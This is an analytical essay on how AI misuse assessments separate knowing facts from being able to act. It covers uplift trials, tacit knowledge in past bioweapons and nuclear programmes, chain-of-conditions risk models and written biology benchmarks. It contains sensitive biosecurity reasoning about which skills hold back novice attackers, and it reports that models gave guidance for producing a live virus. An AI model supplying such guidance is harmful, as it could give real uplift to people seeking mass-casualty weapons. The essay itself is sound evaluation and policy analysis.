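# Knowing how and being able to act: how AI misuse assessments separate information from execution

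## What lies between knowing how to cause harm and being able to do it?

AI misuse assessments test whether an AI model would help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run them, and the results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs. Many of the tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something harmful itself or help a person do it. Some use written questions, while others record how far people get in a laboratory or how far a model gets on a simulated network. Written and practical tests can give conflicting results for the same generation of models, and much of the argument over AI and weapons is about how to interpret those conflicts.

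Biology is the best-known case. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes open-ended questions on which, by December 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than biologists with PhDs. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 beginners, 5.2% of those given access to leading models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

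The UK AI Security Institute wrote that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives. But models may still be useful in the laboratory. The institute also reported internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

Such studies usually measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that AI access causes compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. People who spend eight weeks in a laboratory tend to improve with or without a chatbot, so a study needs a control group of comparable people who attempt the same work without the AI. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to the groups by chance, and found no statistically significant effect on completion. This null result does not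 show that the effect is zero.

Uplift also depends on who is trying to do what. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that uplift is hard to define without a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm, with which resources and by what general route. They suggest that for a lone amateur with poor equipment, the right measure may be whether the person finishes at all, while for someone with a particular target it may be how much they can produce. The same AI model could help one of these people and not the other. Their own study, a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, aimed to measure what they call real uplift, a gain in what an untrained person can competently do in a laboratory. They contrast this with knowledge-based uplift, a gain in what a person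 can describe or plan.

### Facts, know-how and ability

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle discussed a similar contrast in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting the right truths and then putting them into practice. Ryle observed that a boy who can only recite the rules of chess does not yet know how to play, and that another boy may play correctly after watching others even though he cannot state the rules. A surgeon's skill likewise shows in how the surgeon's hands move, not in the medical truths the surgeon can state. Ryle thought a good surgeon must know medical science but must also have learnt a great deal by practice, including much that later writers would call tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that is hard to put into words.

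An argument from regress underlies the examples. If every intelligent act required a person to consider a suitable rule first, they would have to pick that rule out from thousands that do not fit the case. People can make that choice well or badly, so it too would require considering a rule first, as would the choice of that rule, and nobody could ever begin. At some point a person has to apply what they know without first consulting a rule. A beginner with a complete set of instructions is in this position whenever something goes wrong and several of the instructions might be relevant.

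Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. But she could watch a friend cycle past, hear "that is a way for you to ride", believe it, and still not know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she must grasp the fact in a practical way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that critics find this addition obscure, and that some suspect it assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain.

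They also distinguished know-how from ability, pointing out that a ski instructor may know how to perform a complex stunt without being able to perform it. Later philosophers described such an instructor, Pat, who has taught these stunts for twenty years but has never managed to do one, though some of his pupils have won international medals. Of 190 people who considered the case, 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he cannot do them.

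Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, is unconvinced and asks why Pat can't do the stunts. If his skis are broken, he has the ability but lacks the means to use it. If he has severe arthritis, he knows how someone else could do the stunt, or how he could in better health, but it is doubtful that he knows how he could do it now. Barker concludes that know-how, in the sense under debate, does entail ability. Others reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing a general ability from the circumstantial ability to act here and now. A pianist who has lost her arms may keep the general ability but lack the circumstantial one.

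An assessor can draw three separate questions from that dispute without settling it. Does the person know the relevant facts? Do they have the practised know-how to carry out the work in suitable conditions? Can they do it in their actual conditions, with the equipment, materials and time they have? A written test mostly measures knowledge of the facts. A trial in a stocked laboratory tests know-how, but because the researchers provide the laboratory, it cannot show whether a participant could have obtained one.

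Pat's pupils complicate the example because they can do the ski stunt that he teaches but cannot do himself. A chatbot is in roughly Pat's position because it cannot act physically, so how much it adds may depend heavily on how skilled its user already is.

### Harm as a chain of conditions

To cause large-scale harm, a person generally needs intent, information about what would work, and a workable plan. They also need materials and access, whether to a workplace or to the system they mean to attack. They need hands-on skill, enough organisation to keep a long project going, and some way of avoiding detection until it is finished. Lacking any one of these can be enough to stop them.

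Risk analysts often turn such a list into a multiplication. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies three quantities to get the expected harm per year: *N*, the number of attempts a year; *P*, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage; and *H*, the expected harm from a success. *P* is itself a product, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, where each term is the chance of passing one stage for somebody who has passed all the earlier ones.

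Intent belongs in the chain because people who are able to cause harm may rarely want to. *Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, describes the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one as two groups with little or no overlap. If that is right, some of the world's safety comes from this separation, and an AI that gave the second group the skills of the first would reduce that safety even if it taught the experts nothing.

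AI systems differ in which conditions they could affect. A chatbot answers questions, so it mainly affects information and planning, but it can also coach the user. In mid-2025 the UK AI Security Institute saw models beat experts for the first time at troubleshooting questions that included images of laboratory work. A chatbot may therefore be able to provide part of the skill, although the user still has to do the physical work. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, could take over more of the planning and some of the organisation. It could also do the skilled work when the harm happens on a computer.

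A laboratory service, meaning a company or automated facility that runs experiments to a customer's instructions, could replace the customer's own lab work and equipment. It would also involve another party who might notice something wrong and refuse, which makes avoiding detection harder. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that laboratory automation may turn some physical barriers into informational ones, and AI is best at supplying information. Intent is the condition these systems affect least directly, though an easier path might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

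### One hundred people

Success rates for the separate stages cannot show how much better information would help. Suppose 100 people have the same harmful aim and face only an information stage and a skill stage. Twenty would pass the information stage and five would pass the skill stage.

If information and skill are independent, a fifth of the five skilled people are also informed, so one person passes both stages. Giving everyone perfect information raises that number to five. But the five skilled people might all be among the twenty who are already informed, perhaps because they learnt both things in the same training. In that case, five people succeed with or without perfect information from AI. At the other extreme, none of the skilled people is informed, and perfect information raises the number from zero to five.

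| How the groups overlap | Succeed at the start | With perfect information for all | With perfect skill for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and skill are independent | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| All 5 skilled people are informed | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| No skilled person is informed | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The claim that "skill is the bottleneck" could mean that skill limits how many people can succeed, so that no amount of information lets more than five people succeed. That is true in every row. It could also mean that better information makes no difference, which is true only where the skilled are already informed. The first claim is much easier to establish, and it does not imply the second.

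The example also shows how multiplying the stages can give a wrong answer. When all the skilled people are informed, the chance of passing the information stage is 20%, and the chance of then passing the skill stage is 5 in 20, or 25%. The product is 5%, which is correct. If the first figure rises to 100% and the second stays at 25%, the formula gives 25 successes in a population with only five skilled people. The second figure should have dropped to 5%, because the 80 newly informed people are all unskilled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes AI uplift at an early stage as carrying through the whole product. That holds only if the additional people who pass the early stage are as likely to pass the later ones as those who were already passing it.

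In this example, information helps only people who have the skill but lack the information, and a trial that recruits novices will include few of them. METR makes the related point that the trial by Hong and colleagues directly tested one threat model, a novice at the bench, and that studies of whether AI helps teams of experts will be substantially harder to run.

When information and skill are independent, success rises from 1% to 5%. The relative uplift, the ratio of the two success rates, is five, and the absolute uplift, the difference between them, is four percentage points. The same distinction matters in published results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were "4.16×" more accurate than novices without it on tasks done wholly on a computer ("in silico"). That figure is an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of success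 (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the other's. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly three and a half and a gain of about twelve percentage points.

An odds ratio alone gives little information about the absolute gain. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with non-experts using only the internet. That ratio is consistent with a rise in the success rate from 1% to about 4.5%, or from 30% to about 67%.

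Further stages shrink the absolute uplift. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the people who get past the information and skill stages would also obtain the materials, keep the project going and escape notice. In the independent case, the chance of completing every required stage rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The relative uplift is still fivefold, but the absolute uplift is 0.04 of a percentage point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* can therefore hold both that uplift multiplies through the chain and that very large uplift on information may not raise the total chance by much while the physical stages stay hard.

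### What the simple chain leaves out

A small chance of success per person is less reassuring when many people try. If 1,000 people a year each made one independent attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success that year would be about 10%. At 5 in 10,000, it would be about 39%. These figures are not estimates, because the number of attempts is invented, but they show why an assessment of the overall risk has to include the number of attempts as well as each person's chance of success. The harm from a single success may also be very large.

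People can also try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. But one person's attempts are seldom independent. Someone without a necessary piece of equipment may fail all ten times, and a person who learns from mistakes will have a better than 40% chance. In the Los Alamos pilot, two of the five participants with AI failed at first, and one of them succeeded on a second attempt after brief guidance from an expert, which a person working alone would not have had.

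A trial with a fixed end counts slow learners as failures, but an actual offender may have years to learn. During those years, the offender may also lose interest, run out of money or get caught.

Teamwork has a larger effect on the calculation. Each of the 100 people had to pass both stages alone, but a team can pass them if one member has the information and another has the skill. Even if no skilled person is informed, an informed person can recruit a skilled one. A chatbot's information may add nothing for that pair, but it might let the skilled person work without an informed partner and so avoid the risk of approaching a stranger. A single stage may also have several routes. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so an estimate based on one route can be too low.

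Would-be offenders also differ enormously in what they can do. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a world in which powerful actors are rare, weak ones are common, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. In this model, a powerful actor is the likely source of a biological event, even though weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. For example, if 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at every step and one strong actor has a 90% chance, then over five steps the weak actors together can expect 0.01 successes and the strong actor 0.59. With only two steps, the weak actors can expect 10 successes and the strong actor 0.81.

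In Sandberg and Nelson's model, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls, and when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most. An AI system that does a hard step for the user could therefore change who is likely to succeed, while one that eases a step most people already pass would change very little.

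## How far does tacit knowledge hold back people without training?

People who doubt that a chatbot could lead an amateur to a biological weapon usually point to the hands-on skill required. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that written procedures for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but a procedure may say to do something gently when only practice teaches how gently. Biologists get that practice through a kind of apprenticeship, failing many times beside someone who has done the work for years.

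How much a lack of tacit knowledge holds back untrained people depends on whether a harmful project needs the missing skill and whether that skill takes two weeks or ten years to learn. Biosecurity researchers disagree on both points and use the term "tacit knowledge" to mean different things.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the US intelligence journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared state control of science, and he reasoned that officials had no business directing it if it depended on knowledge too personal for any of them to possess.

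The sociologist Harry Collins came to tacit knowledge by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. They seemed to be learning something like a language rather than collecting separate pieces of information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, Collins admits that his earlier writings had conflated three different things.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the expert may be keeping it secret or may not realise that the learner needs it. Anyone who noticed the gap could fill it with a sentence or two. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind.

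Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Chicago Reference, summarising Collins's book, gives the example of balancing on a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how they do it. Collins thinks science could in principle describe the skill, although anyone who read the description would still have to practise.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on sharing the judgement of a social group. Collins writes that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit by building step by step on what we know now.

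A learner can't easily tell the three apart, because each feels like something only another person can pass on, and most real tasks involve all of them. This makes the history of weapons programmes hard to interpret. When a laboratory succeeds only after an expert visits, the expert may have taught a skill that takes months to learn, or may have mentioned an unwritten detail that a chatbot could also supply.

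SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, uses a similar scheme in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which distinguishes weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. Weak knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, or already has, but that is hard to find in practice. Somatic knowledge means much the same as it does for Collins. Communal knowledge lies in the coordinated expertise of a group. Unlike Collins's collective knowledge, some of it might be possible to write down, because a team's unwritten routines could be weak knowledge spread across its members.

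### What weapons programmes found hard

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to examine whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. They concluded that, in a qualified sense, it could. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, a state that later wanted the weapon would have to do something closer to reinventing it than to looking up how to build it.

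Designers at the two main US weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even very large simulation programs had not removed the need for human judgement, and that no more than a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article about the research, also describes two attempts to copy the first American design. Soviet physicists had a sketch, measurements and a detailed description from a spy, and top priority from Stalin, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

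The country was wrecked by war and also had to make a massive effort to produce the nuclear material, so nobody can say how much of the four years was spent relearning technique. The British case fits a simple version of the theory poorly, because Britain had people with first-hand experience. Perhaps the knowledge that mattered was spread across the several thousand staff at Los Alamos, or the delay had other causes.

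Dennis adds a case from the United States, where a second weapons laboratory opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge of the first. Its first two tests failed. Its staff had state support and did not have to steal plans, so lack of skill is a better explanation for the failures here, although they had also chosen unfamiliar designs and materials. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower". A programme without it fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but may still succeed.

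For biology, the most direct evidence comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University. She and a colleague recorded oral histories with former scientists, technicians and managers from the US and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that one new Soviet institute recruited leading civilian specialists and still spent about five years learning weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they worked with. Skill with one organism did not carry over well to another, so a group that failed with one and switched would have to start again.

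Her article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Soviet institute sent a finished weapon design to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory had extensive written procedures and samples, but it took five years to produce the weapon. Scientists from the design institute had to work beside the staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the procedure to the site took three further years of experiments, and the result differed from the original.

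This is good evidence that documents were not enough, because the factory already had the information, samples and trained workforce that people worried about biological weapons tend to focus on. The case can't show which kind of tacit knowledge the visitors brought, or whether a less demanding project would have needed them.

In her interviews, a former Soviet scientist first said that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he kept adding things the group would have to know, until he decided that it would not be so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. Experts may well forget how much they know. But asking for the requirements of every stage also invites a list of difficulties, so the second answer is not necessarily more accurate.

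Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines US judgements about a Soviet weapon, supposed mobile laboratories in Iraq and two experiments in synthetic genomics. According to Patel (2013), reporting on a talk about the book, one of its arguments is that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge a weapon also requires. This is evidence of a gap in assessments, but it includes no estimate of how long a small group would take. Vogel's earlier article, *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), noted that policymakers also needed new ways to measure how fast weapons scientists' tacit knowledge fades once a programme closes.

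### Would a small group face the same troubles?

Small groups have neither a superpower's budget nor a sister institute that can send tutors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that secrecy makes them worse because it restricts who can learn from whom. On this view, amateurs should struggle more than the states did.

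But some of the states' troubles were specific to government programmes. In her 2014 book, she blames the slow Soviet progress partly on rigid central planning, political interference and faked results, and the weak American programme on poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. Three people in a rented building would not have these problems, or have to satisfy an army that wants a dependable product.

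In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated the book, and one contributor, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, pressed this point about aims. Hymans agreed with most of the argument and called the lone terrorist with a basement weapon of mass destruction a "complete Hollywood fantasy". But he complained that the book never made clear what would count as success. A military wants a weapon it can aim, with predictable effects that spare its own troops. Somebody who only wants to kill people doesn't need any of that, so mass killing might be easier than making a battlefield weapon. On the book's timeline, the Soviet weapon was still years from completion in 1979, when a plant accidentally released dangerous material that, by Hymans's account, might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

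Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined a weapon in a footnote as something that can cause mass casualties when delivered, "not simply highly localized contamination". She excluded the accident because the material was still under development. She also excluded a poisoning by a religious group in Oregon, which she described as a crude release meant for local effect.

The definition is reasonable, but it limits what her evidence can show. She classes South Africa's programme as a failure because it never reached the weaponisation stage. Hymans points out that its main task was to develop assassination weapons, which death squads then used extensively, so it could also be counted a success. The histories are strong evidence that a small group would fail if it attempted what the superpowers attempted, but much weaker evidence about a group that would settle for less. MacKenzie and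 Spinardi add a similar caution about nuclear weapons, since nothing they found ruled out a crude device built fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts.

### The lone attacker

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the US research organisation RAND, that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier has created a false sense of security in AI safety assessments. In an earlier version, they wrote that assessments "mistakenly assume" that biological weapons require tacit knowledge.

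Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, which he used in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, says that he had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on what he found online. He went through every stage from first idea to use. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and repeatedly find out why something had gone wrong.

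Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in work with animal viruses. Even if that is right, complexity is only one source of difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about biology rests on another, the unpredictability of living material, which changes and reacts to small differences in handling and surroundings. A long chemical procedure could be more complex than a biological one and still give more consistent results.

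One success shows that an untrained person can complete a hard technical project, but it may still be true that very few can. If 100 untrained people each attempted such a project with an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. A barrier that stops 99% of people would therefore still, more often than not, leave a case for researchers to write about. Nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up unnoticed. Even a 1% success rate could be far too high for public safety.

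The case also fits a different conclusion from Brent and McKelvey's. The attacker gained practical know-how without a teacher, by practising, failing and adjusting, which is how people usually acquire tacit knowledge. The case is therefore evidence that a determined person can gain some tacit knowledge alone, and weaker evidence that the work requires none. The attacker also learned this before chatbots existed, so the case can't show how much AI would have added. If ordinary internet sources were enough for him, AI might have saved him time without changing the outcome.

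To show what AI might add, Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus in the laboratory. They divide practical know-how into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, and argue that models can describe each one in words. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the missing knowledge cannot be put into words, but a less complete answer to the cyclist's problem, because the conversations tested what the models could describe without requiring a novice to turn the descriptions into working results.

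### Skills that take weeks and skills that take years

Jia and colleagues make a more modest and stronger case. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, since it often takes years of practice with access to mentors. But they object that people group it with basic technique, which makes the whole category look harder than it is. They sort laboratory skills by how long each takes to acquire.

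| Type of skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual technique | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment, scale, organisms or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

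The estimates draw on what SecureBio describes as about 60 years of its scientists' combined laboratory experience, so they are informed judgements, not measurements. Jia and colleagues support them by citing the 131,500 biological and biomedical science degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international synthetic-biology competition, each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these students had teachers and working equipment, and they were not hiding what they were doing. Fewer amateurs teach themselves in community or home laboratories, but they more closely resemble the person security analysts worry about.

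Some apparent disagreements about basic skill shrink when practice time is considered. Olvera writes that students may need more than 50 attempts to learn to handle small volumes of liquid properly. A student could make 50 attempts in a few days, which agrees with the first row of the table. One reader with laboratory experience, commenting under the essay, called it slightly exaggerated and said ordinary coordination is enough for most such work.

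The table also suggests that a chatbot as good as a supervisor might help beginners much more with judgement than with manual technique. Supervision cuts the time for manual technique from weeks to days, so the chatbot would save a beginner a few weeks, which is a small gain for somebody prepared to spend a year. The skills lower down the table need experienced judgement, which beginners have no easy way to get.

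Jia and colleagues conclude that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. Their spectrum sets out how long each skill takes to learn, but not which skills a harmful project requires, so it does not establish this. Any detailed public proof would describe the route, so outsiders have to take the premise largely on trust. The same applies to the opposing claim that every route needs an expert.

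### The reply from Georgetown

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers arguments of this type in a Georgetown article that appeared before SecureBio's, though she names no opponents. She writes that some analysts define tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that better tools could easily put into words. She accepts that such tips exist, but adds personal skills that people are not aware of having, communal knowledge that no single team member fully possesses, and organisational work habits that affect whether experiments succeed. When a team breaks up, its members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear.

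Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that all these forms are necessary to repeat past work or adapt it to a new purpose. That seems too strong as a general rule, since students repeat standard experiments every term without belonging to the team that devised them. The claim is more plausible for long projects with many specialised stages, the kind her cases come from. She would say that these projects are the relevant ones, because turning a laboratory organism into a weapon takes further stages, each needing different skills.

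Her point about local conditions is harder to dismiss. A written procedure is based on the equipment, supplies and expertise available where it was written. A new site will differ, so the procedure has to be adapted, and a beginner may not know how. Jia and colleagues include this skill in their table and say it takes months to years to acquire. If every procedure needs adapting at a new site, nobody can get by with only the skills in the first three rows. But they also say that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of user error, in which case a beginner could often follow the instructions badly and still get a result.

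Both could be right about different procedures. Methods that thousands of students learn have usually come to tolerate mistakes through long use, unlike a method that only one specialist team has practised. Dennis describes a now-standard way of copying DNA that at first worked only for a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and users now only need to learn to use the machine.

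She also argues that a user without basic knowledge can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this some support, since *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models frequently gave its participants incorrect advice. But that finding also weakens tacit knowledge as an explanation for the novices' failures, because bad information was part of what held them back, and newer models may give correct information.

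### Which disagreements are about facts?

Part of the argument is about what "tacit" means. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An AI model might supply knowledge that nobody has yet written down, but it could not supply knowledge that nobody can write down, at least in a text conversation.

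*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that, under Brent and McKelvey's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Any skill a model manages to describe is then no longer tacit, which makes it much easier to defend the claim that weapons do not require tacit knowledge. It is just as unhelpful to treat every failure by a well-informed group as proof that the group lacked tacit knowledge, because then no failure could count against the claim that such knowledge is necessary. It is more useful to ask whether a description enables a beginner to do the task, and how much practice the beginner also needs.

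The word "weapon" causes a similar problem. Suppose an amateur spends a year learning basic technique and then contaminates one building. SecureBio could cite this as evidence that inexperience is a poor safeguard, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept every detail and still maintain that nobody had made a biological weapon. "Barrier" is ambiguous too, since a three-year delay is a barrier to a group that the police will find in two years, but only a nuisance to one that they never find.

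Even if everyone agreed on the terms, other disagreements would remain, the largest being whether any route to mass casualties avoids the skills that take years to learn. Jia and colleagues think basic skills are enough for the simplest harmful route, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks production, processing and delivery each require expertise that one person is unlikely to have. The historical cases support her view for elaborate programmes. For simple ones, neither side has published evidence that would settle the question.

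They also disagree about how fast technology is removing the need for skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that people have predicted this of each new biological technology since the 1980s, yet expertise has remained the main obstacle. Those past predictions are a good reason for caution, but the programmes she studied in most depth ended decades ago, and the kind of ignorance that held back the laser builders is now easier to correct. *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) was already considering how information technology might erode the barrier, but also warned that debates about the threat often neglected tacit knowledge.

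Automation could go further, because it can replace a skill without anyone having to learn it. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts whom Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments, so the person making the request needs less practical knowledge. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Turner notes that the published work does not establish that a novice could use such a system for dangerous work.

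The remaining factual question is whether an AI model can stand in for a mentor. The Soviet factory needed visitors who could watch its staff work and notice mistakes the staff had not thought to mention. A chatbot that only answers questions depends on the beginner to notice that something is wrong and describe it. A model that can interpret photographs or video depends less on what the beginner notices and describes. Trials with novices can test how much difference this makes.

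## What do written tests of dangerous knowledge show?

A laboratory trial takes weeks and needs laboratory space and supervisors, so much of the published evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from tests done at a computer. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the evaluations of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Other written tests ask for a laboratory plan, or give a beginner a chatbot and several hours to solve a problem. The more realistic tests cover more of the steps between information and harm, but none includes physical laboratory work.

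### Question sets

In the simplest tests, a model answers a fixed list of questions and a program compares its choices with a key. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used set, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the creators mainly wanted to help researchers make models forget hazardous knowledge. A high score shows that a model has information, which is only one of the things a person needs to cause harm.

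The UK AI Security Institute wrote harder question sets, which it keeps private. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In December 2025, the institute reported that the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts in biology. That increase is relative to the experts' 38%, so the top score was about 61%.

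World Class Bio, a test from SecureBio, covers rarer knowledge, with 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could be expected to answer. The questions are not multiple choice, and the marking scheme lists points each answer must include and errors it must avoid. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2% and beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

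### Troubleshooting, with and without pictures

Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what to change, so they test some of the judgement that biologists usually gain by practice. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes 82 such multiple-choice questions. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the question writers altered or removed steps in published procedures, and the model has to work back from a bad result to the faulty step. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the mistakes people make, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct version of the procedure.

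Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory problems, and the writers tried to choose ones whose answers are not on the internet. In the usual format, the model sees four to ten statements and scores only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

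All-or-nothing marking can make differences in judgement look larger than they are. Suppose a question has five statements and mistakes on them are independent. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, while someone who judges 88% correctly will do so about 53% of the time. The model's score is more than double the experts', but the difference in judgement could be much smaller. Strict marking may still be appropriate, since one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

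Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test uses a similar format for organisms that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting refusals as failures would make the score partly a measure of safeguards, while leaving them out would mean scoring the models on different sets of questions.

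Many of the virology test's questions include a picture, so SecureBio reports scores for the text-only questions as well as for the full set. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) compared 27 models on the text-only questions, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scored twice as high as the virologists.

The UK AI Security Institute tests text and picture questions separately. On text questions, experts averaged 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outscored them in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every leading model the institute tested could beat them. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which in biology would mean a score of about 83%. AI judges mark these answers, and the institute says checking the judges' quality remains a significant focus of its work.

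The picture questions imitate a beginner asking for help, for example with contamination or an instrument reading. Experts averaged 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks, and models did not overtake them until mid-2025, a year later than on text questions. Picture questions better indicate how useful a model would be to a beginner, but the test still supplies a relevant picture and a clear question, which a beginner in a laboratory would have to provide.

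Newer tests use messier evidence. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary lab work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report, says that OpenAI worked with the enzyme-design company Ligo and based the tasks on real experiments, using data such as microscope images and photographs of bacterial plates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

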